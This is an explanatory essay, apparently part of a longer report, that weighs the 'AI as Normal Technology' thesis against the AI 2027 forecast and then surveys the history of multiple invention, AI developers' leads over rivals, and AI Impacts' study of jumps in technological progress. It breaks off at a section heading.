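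| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

As historical evidence for the first limit, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI researchers sidelined neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades. They also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on this limit, which is sensible, because AI systems have improved very quickly despite it.

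The second limit comes from the harm that mistakes can do. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned in a few hours to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. This process took more than two decades, because a car that makes mistakes can kill people. AI systems for offices face a milder version of the problem. Much of what a firm's staff know isn't written down, and the firm may not want to share its private data with an AI company. Benchmarks don't measure most of this. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

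At the third stage, Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as scoring the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, and Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason. For example, the company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the doctor's diagnosis. The failure is good evidence that hospitals ought to be cautious, but weaker evidence that they are, because they were using the tool while it was failing.

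The slow electrification of factories is the main evidence for the fourth limit. Law can also hold a technology back or help it along. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a 2000 law making electronic signatures valid helped American online trade, and that drone use grew rapidly after federal regulators set clear rules in 2016. But air traffic controllers still depend on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the delay in replacing it is clearly very expensive.

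### Fast progress and slow effects

Many people think Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical about what AI can do. Interest in their essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, and they found that rise strange. They expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their argument.

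Part of their reasoning is that once a machine can do a task cheaply, the task loses much of its value, and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. Narayanan's favourite example is radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Ten years later, radiologists' employment and wages are still rising, according to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of all work to consist of telling AI systems exactly what to do and checking that they did it.

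They apply similar reasoning to recursive self-improvement. An AI system that redesigns itself can remove limits that come from its own design, such as a wasteful algorithm. But many limits lie outside the system, such as a drug trial's need for patients or a regulator's need for evidence. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, four in the laboratory and eight in trials. An AI system that did the laboratory work instantly would cut this to eight years, and improving the system further would not bring the drug to patients any sooner.

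The drug example also shows a weakness in the argument. Most drugs that enter trials fail, so a system that picked better candidates could multiply the number of successful drugs without shortening any trials. Even when external limits fix how long each attempt takes, each attempt can still have a lot of room to achieve more.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They expect automation to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. *AI 2027* also forecasts progress without sudden jumps, but it predicts an extremely steep rise, which it compares to the face of Mount Everest.

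### Adoption without reorganisation

In the summer of 2025, Scott Alexander, a doctor who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and his colleagues replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, while the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the tool to its records and train its doctors, but a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT can type in a treatment plan. Alexander and his colleagues cite one study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. They think such fast adoption was possible because chatbots are general and in some ways resemble people, so a lawyer can consult one much as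 she would a paralegal.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures mix risky uses with mundane ones. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. This figure is the better guide to how doctors used AI in diagnosis because it covers one specific use. But it is about two years old, so it is weak evidence of how doctors use today's systems.

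The boldest users of a technology matter more when they can achieve more alone. The first electric factories did little to raise national productivity for decades. A law firm that uses AI well might win clients from slower rivals within a few years. A bold hospital has less freedom, because regulators and malpractice courts constrain it.

Most of the argument in the AI Futures Project's scenario concerns AI companies, governments and armed forces, so it doesn't depend much on hospitals. AI companies face little regulation, employ people who are very good at using AI, and can use a new model in their own research immediately. In one survey, 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor's chain mainly describes how AI reaches the wider economy, and they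 explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

### AI that could help with its own adoption

Factory owners needed architects and engineers to rebuild their plants around electric motors. A capable enough AI system might do much of this kind of work itself. Alexander and his colleagues accept that industry will be harder to change than offices, because it may need robots and refitted factories, but they expect AI to help with the engineering and the paperwork. They also think AI companies with superintelligent systems could use those systems to influence governments and cut red tape.

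An AI system could write the software that connects it to a firm's records and explain to nervous staff how it works, but at present people do much of this work. OpenAI, for instance, sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its systems into their business. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a sign that AI companies have accepted the hard work of adoption, but the companies would also very much like to automate that work.

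Unwritten knowledge is harder for an AI system to acquire. A bright new employee needs months to learn how a firm really works, and an AI system might too. But once one copy had learned this, the firm could run thousands with the same knowledge, which it can't do with employees. Each firm would still have to train its own system, since few would share their secrets with competitors.

Alexander and his colleagues think Narayanan and Kapoor also underestimate how quickly AI could learn. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so they see no reason why AI must always need decades of data. That is a fair point about learning, but a carmaker must also prove that its car is safe. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. To be 95 percent sure that its cars were no deadlier than that, a carmaker would need them to drive more than 200 million miles without a death,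 however quickly they had learned. A smarter AI system might find other ways to demonstrate safety, such as better simulations, but regulators would have to trust those methods.

The two camps also disagree about whether people will remain useful as supervisors. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. They accept chess as an exception because speed matters so much in it, but think few real tasks are like it. Olivia Helens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), thinks chess is a warning. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov argued that a person and a computer together could beat the best computer alone. Helens says this advantage ended around 2013. She also points to predicting the shapes of proteins, where speed was not the obstacle and AI raised accuracy from about 40 to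 about 90 percent.

If supervisors stopped adding anything, firms would have less reason to reorganise around them, which would remove an important source of delay. Chess is an easy place for supervisors to become unnecessary, though, because the rules are fixed and the winner is clear. A supervisor in a hospital or a bank also carries legal responsibility, which a more capable machine doesn't remove.

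### Harm that does not wait for adoption

Helens agrees that institutions may take up AI slowly, but she thinks this is evidence about institutions and very little evidence about AI. A slow change can still be unlike any earlier one. She also argues that the most concrete catastrophic risk requires hardly any adoption, because if an AI system made it much easier to design a dangerous pathogen, one malicious user could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

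The journalist Derek Thompson reached a similar position in May 2026, accepting the case for slow effects on jobs but not the reassurance about risk. Kapoor replied that month in the *AI as Normal Technology* newsletter, and granted that attackers don't have to go through slow organisational adoption. But he argued that the forecast about jobs had always depended on the speed of diffusion, while the claim about misuse had depended on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

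Kapoor's answer to misuse is resilience, which means strengthening the defences that attackers must get past, whatever tools they use. Email filters stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a chatbot wrote them, and companies that sell biological materials can screen their customers. He prefers this to restricting what AI companies may release, partly because developers can copy one another's techniques and rival states can match the best models within months. Governments were able to limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, and he sees no equivalent for AI.

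But defences have to spread too. Thousands of hospitals and water companies updating their software would face all the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, while an attacker would face few of them. The slow adoption that protects jobs could therefore leave defenders exposed. Kapoor partly concedes this when he blames sclerosis in the federal government for weak investment in resilience. He warns that if governments don't improve, they may be forced into more burdensome and less effective restrictions.

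### The joint statement

In July 2025 some members of both camps spent two days at a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, looking for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they didn't find any. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a statement, which Kapoor, Narayanan and three *AI 2027* authors rewrote until it represented their views. The magazine Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

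They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, if AI automates one part of a job, people will move to other parts. If it automates one part of AI research, the remaining parts will limit overall progress. The *AI 2027* team adds that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI.

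Both sides also agree that strong AGI in the next decade would not be normal, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed. They think this is unlikely because they expect strong AGI to need a long feedback loop with the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least 50 years. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, each two to four years later than their estimates when they published their scenario.

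They want AI companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test AI systems, and governments to watch for companies that automate AI research in secret. They also agree that current AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

### Observations that would tell against each side

This agreement makes much popular evidence useless for choosing between the two camps. Thompson points out that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American growth was average and unemployment was under 5 percent, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but *AI 2027* also predicts that early 2029 will look much like 2025. Both camps also thought it possible that AI systems would match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, so high scores alone are not evidence for either side.

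Strong AGI by about 2035 would be the clearest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. It would also count against their view if hospitals, courts and banks quickly handed consequential decisions to AI without long testing. They made the unusually precise prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander and his colleagues think forecasting may be close to its limit but see no reason why that limit should be at the human level.

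The case made in *AI 2027* would be weaker if AI companies automated nearly all of their research and progress hardly sped up, because that would suggest that the obstacles had been outside the AI systems. Both sides said they would not be very surprised if AI systems still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029, but the *AI 2027* side thinks failures on such simple tasks will probably be gone within ten years. If they persisted into the late 2030s, that would count heavily against its view.

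In some ways, AI seems to have progressed faster in 2026 than both camps expected. In the joint statement, they said that AI systems would not work alone for long periods until strong AGI arrived. In May 2026, Google claimed that a few dozen AI agents had built a computer operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out in their newsletter that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code. Simple operating systems are also common student projects, so the agents may have relied on existing examples. Even so, they accepted the mounting evidence that agents can make progress on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

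Both sides also expected that AI would still not be discovering new science independently in early 2029. Helens cites OpenAI's 2026 announcement that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, which makes this expectation look too cautious, at least for mathematics. But Narayanan and Kapoor's external limits matter least in mathematics, because a mathematician needs no patients or factories and can check a proof on paper. Comparable discoveries in medicine would be much harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain.

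Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not forecast meaningfully better than trained people may soon be tested. According to Helens, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had passed the median member of the public and, on a simple extrapolation, would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Matching them would not refute the prediction, but a clear lead over human teams using their own software would.

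Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60 percent chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. If that happens, the joint statement's central disagreement could be tested within a few years.

The idea that AI can speed its own adoption has less support so far. If AI systems became easier to use as they improved, people should be using them for more of their work each year. In the American surveys, weekly hours per user at work stayed flat while the systems improved greatly. Most of those workers were probably using chatbots rather than agents that can rearrange a job, so the figures don't rule the idea out, but they are what Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted.

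## Simultaneous invention and gradual accumulation

Most of the delays described so far begin once an invention exists. How inventions come about matters for whether one AI company could get far ahead of the rest, and whether stopping that company would stop the technology. Benoît Godin's *Innovation Without the Word* (2013) describes how the American sociologist William Ogburn studied the origins, spread and effects of inventions and used the term "cultural lag" for the time society takes to adjust to them. Ogburn thought this adjustment was slow but the inventions themselves were close to inevitable.

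### A list of 148 coincidences

In 1922 Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. Historians now call this multiple discovery. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) says they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six the electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they argued that inventions are inevitable only once their preconditions exist, and that nobody can know them in advance.

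In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He saw independent discovery by several people as normal and discovery by only one as odd. Other people are often close to a discovery that seems to have a single author, but they stop work when they read that someone has beaten them. The physicist Henry Cavendish left many of his results unpublished, and later scientists rediscovered them without knowing of his work.

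Merton still thought genius mattered. In his view, a genius makes discoveries that would otherwise take many people, though rarely ones that nobody else could make. He found that a total of 30 other scientists had independently made at least 32 of Lord Kelvin's discoveries. In a later paper, Merton (1963) noted that lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all repeatedly pointed out multiple discovery, so the idea was itself an example of it.

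Two other scholars explained why inventors so often converge. S. C. Gilfillan traced the ship from the floating log to the motor vessel in *Inventing the Ship* (1935) and found that small changes had accumulated over a long time, mostly through the work of forgotten people. The economic historian Abbott Payson Usher agreed that inventions accumulate but denied that they arrive automatically. In his account, someone notices an unsatisfied need, events bring together the necessary materials and ideas, an inventor has the insight that connects them, and others revise the result until it works well. The insight can come late. According to the engineering writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, the ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them.

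### How the aeroplane came together

Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011) makes the fullest recent case for simultaneous invention. It examines the most celebrated inventions of the last two centuries, including the aeroplane, and argues that nearly all had several independent inventors, grew by small improvements, or both.

In 1799 the English baronet George Cayley sketched a craft with fixed wings, a body and a tail. In the 1870s Alphonse Pénaud designed a tail that kept a model aircraft stable, and Horatio Phillips later developed the curved wing sections that others adopted. Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides in the 1890s before a crash killed him. In 1899 Wilbur and Orville Wright asked the Smithsonian Institution for everything it had on flight, and received an account of most of this work. Octave Chanute, an experienced engineer, also advised them.

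Aviators before the Wrights lacked a good way to steer. Lilienthal had steered by swinging his body. The Wrights used cables to twist the wings, and linked the same cables to the rudder so that the aircraft stayed stable as it turned. Lemley treats this as their one real contribution, which understates their work. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published tables, so they built a wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing shapes and then designed their own propellers. On 17 December 1903 they made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

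Nine days before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, Samuel Langley's rival aircraft fell into the Potomac. Langley, the head of the Smithsonian, had $50,000 from the US War Department and an engine of about 52 horsepower, compared with the Wrights' 12, but he had no proven way to control an aircraft in flight.

By October 1905 the Wrights could stay up for over half an hour, which nobody else managed for three years. Then their lead disappeared. Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in 1909, and Glenn Curtiss steered with hinged flaps instead of twisting the wings. The Wrights kept their advantage in the United States somewhat longer by suing their competitors, until the government pushed the companies to share patents during the First World War. The aeroplane is a good example of gradual accumulation but a weaker one of simultaneous invention, because in 1903 only one team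 had solved the whole problem.

### When are two inventions the same?

Historians can make simultaneous invention look more common by describing inventions loosely. The economist Jacob Schmookler made this objection to Ogburn and Thomas in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), arguing that many of their "duplicates" were different inventions that shared a name. For example, James Rumsey's steamboat pumped out a jet of water, John Fitch's used mechanical oars, and Robert Fulton's, which succeeded commercially, used paddle wheels. *The Steamboat Inventors* (2022) points out that combining a boat with a steam engine was not enough, because the hull, engine, transmission and propulsion had to suit one another.

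The light bulb has caused a similar dispute. Lemley writes that William Sawyer and Albon Man invented the incandescent bulb and that Edison merely found a better filament. John Howells and Ron Katznelson replied in IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) that none of the cases they checked was nearly simultaneous. They pointed out that Sawyer and Man's lamps lasted only a few hours and that the Supreme Court held their patent invalid in 1895. The short life is strong evidence against Lemley's account, because a lamp that burns out overnight can't replace gas. The ruling is weaker evidence, since the judges objected mainly that Sawyer and Man had claimed far more materials than they had made work. Lea Shaver, another law professor, later sided with Lemley, according to IPBiz's *More on the Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2016). Joseph Swan in England also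 made a practical bulb at about the same time as Edison, so the case for simultaneity doesn't depend on Sawyer and Man.

The objection is weaker against the telephone example. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the US Patent Office on the same day in February 1876. Both wanted to send speech by varying an electric current, and Bell did not get his device to work until the following month.

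Famous cases can't show how often multiple discovery happens, because historians study them for their drama. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, tried to avoid this problem by starting with a list of about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970. He found several plausible attempts for 105 of them, and two or more successes or near-successes for 72. The share hardly varied between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions. It was hard to judge whether attempts were independent. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both vulcanised rubber, for example, but Hancock had begun by studying a sample of Goodyear's.

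### Could it be chance?

The psychologist Dean Simonton argued in the late 1970s that coincidences of this kind need no inevitability. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a certain discovery, and one person's success does not affect another's. On average one person succeeds, but the chance that all of them fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or 37 percent. In general, if the average number of successes is *μ*, the probability of exactly *k* successes follows the Poisson distribution:

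P(*k*) = e^(−*μ*) *μ*^*k* / *k*!

| Average number of successes | Never made | Made once | Made more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

If Merton was right that nearly every discovery would have had several discoverers, the average, *μ*, should be 3 or more. Nobody can count the discoveries that were never made, but the formula also predicts how many multiples have two discoverers, how many have three, and so on. The number with three divided by the number with two should equal *μ*/3. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price tabulated 261 of Merton's cases in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), and the table compares them with the formula's predictions for 1,000 possible discoveries.

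| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Predicted if the average is 1 | Predicted if the average is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 | 224 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 | 224 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 | 168 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 101 |
| 6 or more | 8 | under 1 | 84 |

The data fit an average of about 1 successful inventor per possible invention and rule out 3. Simonton, who collected 579 multiples, got an average of about 0.8. Potter's figures come from a different kind of list but give a similar average of about 0.9, if 72 of 190 inventions had more than one successful inventor. On Simonton's reading, around 40 percent of the inventions that were possible at any time went unmade without anyone noticing their absence.

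That conclusion is too strong for two reasons. Discoveries differ in difficulty and in how many people pursue them, so a single average hides a wide range. The counts also leave out everyone who gave up after hearing that someone else had succeeded. Merton's argument was mainly about these people, who would matter if the first inventor had never existed.

### How often scientists are scooped

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure duplication across whole fields. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American academics in 1966 and found that 63 percent had been scooped at least once in their careers. But only 1.2 percent said it had already happened to their current project, which suggests a risk of roughly 2.5 percent over a whole project.

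Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein got a similar figure from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins. Researchers deposit each structure in a shared database before they publish it, so Hill and Stein could use the deposits, rather than anyone's memory, to see when two teams had been working on the same protein. This happened for 2.9 percent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. In Simonton's formula, that corresponds to an average of about 0.06 successes for each possible discovery.

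Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later scientists regularly cite together in the same brackets, a sign that both report the same finding. He identified 10,927 pairs, many printed back to back in one issue of a journal. His method misses papers with few citations, so it is useful for studying twin discoveries but not for estimating how common they are. Patent records suggest even less duplication. Clancy calculates that official disputes over who invented something first involved about 0.02 percent of American patents.

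Clancy reconciles these low rates with the long lists of famous simultaneous discoveries by arguing that more people work on the important ideas. Proteins whose structures two teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others, and the most popular proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as a typical one. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of making a discovery each year, it will probably still be missing after twenty years. At 10 percent a year, the chance that it is still missing falls to 12 percent. He concludes that central discoveries don't depend on who happens to be working on them, but that more peripheral ones do.

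Cold War mathematics gives some support to this view. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. After the Iron Curtain fell, a colleague from the Soviet Union told him that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on such problems.

Obvious and urgent problems can draw many inventors at once. In 2020 more than 150 teams were looking for a Covid-19 vaccine, according to INSEAD Knowledge, the magazine of a French business school. Pfizer and Moderna announced successful trials a week apart that November. Their vaccines were built on the same earlier research.

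### Can one AI developer stay ahead?

AI capabilities resemble the vaccine more than the Harvard mathematician's problem. The large developers all know what a better system would be worth, and they draw on the same published research, similar chips and much of the same text. The history of invention therefore gives a reason to expect the leader's rivals to be close behind.

So far, leads in AI have been short. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares systems on a set of unusual programming problems and shows the lead changing hands in 2024. Anthropic's Claude models went well past OpenAI's GPT-4 that spring and summer, and in September o1-preview, the first of OpenAI's "thinking" models, overtook them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later, though it did not fully catch up. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download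 and run, had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. An earlier estimate was three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a longer lag for some skills, including six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

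These lags understate how far behind a follower is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a composite index, matching GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5, the best closed model, already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long an open model will take to reach that score. Developers also use new systems internally before releasing them, so a company's real lead can be months longer than its public one.

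The followers also are not independent inventors in Ogburn's sense. They know that a result is possible because somebody has announced it, they hire one another's staff, and they can train their systems on a rival system's output, so they catch up faster than they would by rediscovering the result themselves. A developer that kept a breakthrough completely secret might therefore keep its lead longer than four months. The Wrights stayed ahead for years partly because they stopped flying in late 1905 and showed their machine to almost nobody until 1908.

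### What stopping one project would change

Suppose five laboratories want the same result, and each would need five years on average to get it alone. If they work independently and luck decides when each succeeds, the first success comes after one year on average. Closing one laboratory raises that average to 15 months. With only two laboratories, closing one doubles the average wait from two and a half years to five. The most advanced AI systems cost so much to train that only a handful of companies build them, so stopping one company would cause a longer delay than stopping one inventor of something cheap to develop, like the telephone.

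Restricting something all the laboratories need has much more effect than restricting one laboratory. Langley's money and the Wrights' wind tunnel could not have produced a powered airplane without a light engine, and every AI developer similarly needs advanced chips. In this respect, the theory that inventions arrive when their ingredients exist supports controls on ingredients more than action against any single inventor.

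Closing a company could still do more than cause a delay. If Clancy is right about twigs, the company's general capabilities would soon reappear elsewhere, but an unusual technique that few others were looking for might not. A method for making AI systems safer could be lost this way if rival companies saw no commercial value in it. It is also hard to tell beforehand which techniques will matter. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer in 2017, presented it mainly as a better way to translate between languages.

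### Gradual inputs, abrupt effects

A long accumulation of small steps can still take users by surprise. Engines became steadily lighter for their power throughout the late nineteenth century, but a powered aeroplane could not carry a pilot until its engine could lift its own weight along with the wing and pilot. Gradual improvement in engines therefore led to an abrupt change in what aircraft could do. Incandescent lamps likewise improved in laboratories for years before one lasted long enough to sell.

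AI can cross the same kind of threshold in jobs with many steps, even if no measured quantity jumps above its trend. If a task has 50 steps and an error in any one ruins the result, a system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes the task about 8 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it succeeds 61 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds 95 percent of the time. An employer who looked only at finished work would see a tool that usually failed become dependable after a few rounds of ordinary improvement. The change would be less sharp for systems that notice and correct their own mistakes, because a single error would no longer ruin the job.

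## How often technological progress jumps

A tool can become dependable enough for an employer within months while every measurement of it improves at its usual pace, but sometimes the measurements jump too. Between 2015 and 2020, a small Californian research group called AI Impacts tried to find out how often that happens. It calls a jump above the past trend a discontinuity, and measures its size in years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) was written mainly by Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo. They hoped the record of other technologies would show how likely AI is to jump on its way to human-level ability.

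### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. Some came from questions it posted on Facebook and Quora, some from people hoping for a cash reward, and some from searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers then looked for something to measure. If someone told them that fishing hooks became much stronger in 1997, they might look for data on the strength of hooks, their cost, or how many fish one hook could catch. They usually chose a measure based on what data they could find. In 2019, they had yet to examine or finish about fifty of the suggestions.

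Suppose a technology stands at 600 units and has been improving by 2 units a year. Five years later it reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is 100 years of progress at the old rate, and 5 years really passed, so the jump is 95 years. For a technology that goes from *y*₀ to *y*₁ over *T* years, the size of the jump is

(*y*₁ − *y*₀)/*r* − *T*

if it had been gaining *r* units a year, or

ln(*y*₁/*y*₀)/*g* − *T*

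if it had been growing exponentially at a rate *g*. The choice between these formulas matters a great deal. If the same technology had been growing by 1 percent a year, going from 600 to 800 would have taken 29 years at the old rate, and the jump would be only 24 years. The researchers made this choice by eye, and leaned towards exponential growth when they were unsure.

They recorded every jump of at least ten years and called those of a hundred years or more "large". A researcher then labelled a jump "robust" if it clearly departed from an established trend, which many did not. For example, two obscure eighteenth-century cotton gins appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their time, but so few records survive that those of the machines leading up to them may be missing.

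### Ten large jumps

Of the 38 trends in the study, 20 jumped ahead by at least ten years at least once. In all, 63 events produced 88 such jumps, but only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

| Year | Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
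| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of a single span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
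| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | A copper-oxide superconductor | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust jump. On average, these jumps accounted for about 14 percent of a trend's total progress. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, wrote that large jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not that common.

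These percentages are a loose upper bound, because the group went looking for jumps. Suppose that 5% of technologies have jumped at some time. Someone who asks the public for examples will hear about those technologies disproportionately often, so a third of the resulting list might have jumped. The researchers also followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest, which is a smaller bias in the other direction.

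The 32 percent also covers long histories, some spanning thousands of years, so it isn't the chance of a jump in the near future. The average trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, which implies a 1 percent chance in any decade. That is probably too low for a modern technology of the kind the group studied, because most of the jumps came after 1800, when records are better and progress was faster.

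### Why these trends jumped

Four of the ten events involve the speed of getting something across the Atlantic, where a vehicle or cable must span the whole distance before its speed counts. The Wrights' 1903 aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead of ships if it could have crossed the ocean. But early aeroplanes flew hundreds of feet, and the crossing was at least 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes became faster for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across without stopping in 1919, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, the record reflected all those gains at once.

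Elementary physics explains why the missile had to produce a jump. An intercontinental missile is unpowered for most of its flight, like a thrown stone. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a stone thrown at the best angle lands at a distance of *v*²/*g*, where *v* is its initial speed and *g* is the acceleration of gravity. So a missile must be fast to go far. Grace calculates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, while the fastest aircraft that could carry a weapon across in 1945 flew at 288 knots. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, a missile slow enough to avoid a hundred-year jump would have come down within 300 kilometres of its launch site. Grace points out that comparing the trends in rocket and aircraft speeds could have predicted the jump, because rockets were improving faster and would beat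 every aircraft as soon as they could cross the Atlantic.

The atomic bomb depended on new physics. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the power of explosives, weight for weight, from about half that of TNT to about twice. The bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, because they released energy from atomic nuclei instead of chemical bonds. Physicists had discovered fission only a few years earlier, and as soon as anyone understood that a bomb was possible, it was worth a huge effort. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 money. A bomb also needs a minimum mass of fissile material to explode, so there was no series of small bombs leading up to the large one.

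New physics doesn't guarantee a jump, though. Grace counted roughly seventy comparable advances in basic science in the twentieth century, and only two of them led to events in the table. The atomic bomb also wasn't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction, so there may have been no jump in destruction per dollar in 1945.

The Paris Gun's shells went so high because few people before 1918 had wanted to fire anything that high. German engineers built the gun to frighten Parisians from about 120 kilometres away, and its shells rose 42 kilometres. It carried little explosive, wore out its barrels and was too inaccurate to aim at anything smaller than a city. Someone could probably have built such a gun earlier, with the same drawbacks. The steamship *Great Eastern* is a similar case. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it to carry emigrants to the Far East, but that route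 never had enough passengers, and the ship lost money for years before its owners sold it for laying telegraph cable.

The study's averages fit this explanation. Sixteen of the trends track a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends come closer to measuring how well a product did its main job, and the study found no large jumps in them. An owner who doesn't mind losing money can double the length of a ship, but it's much harder to double its profit. This is some reason to expect fewer jumps in AI abilities that many rich companies are already trying to improve, and more in abilities that nobody has yet tried hard to develop.

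An invention's fame is a poor guide to whether it was a jump in progress. Penicillin made syphilis treatment far less unpleasant, but American deaths from the disease were already falling quickly before doctors used it widely. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was probably 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, though the evidence for that is weak. American cotton production was growing just as fast before the gin as after it.

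### How the choice of curve changes the answer

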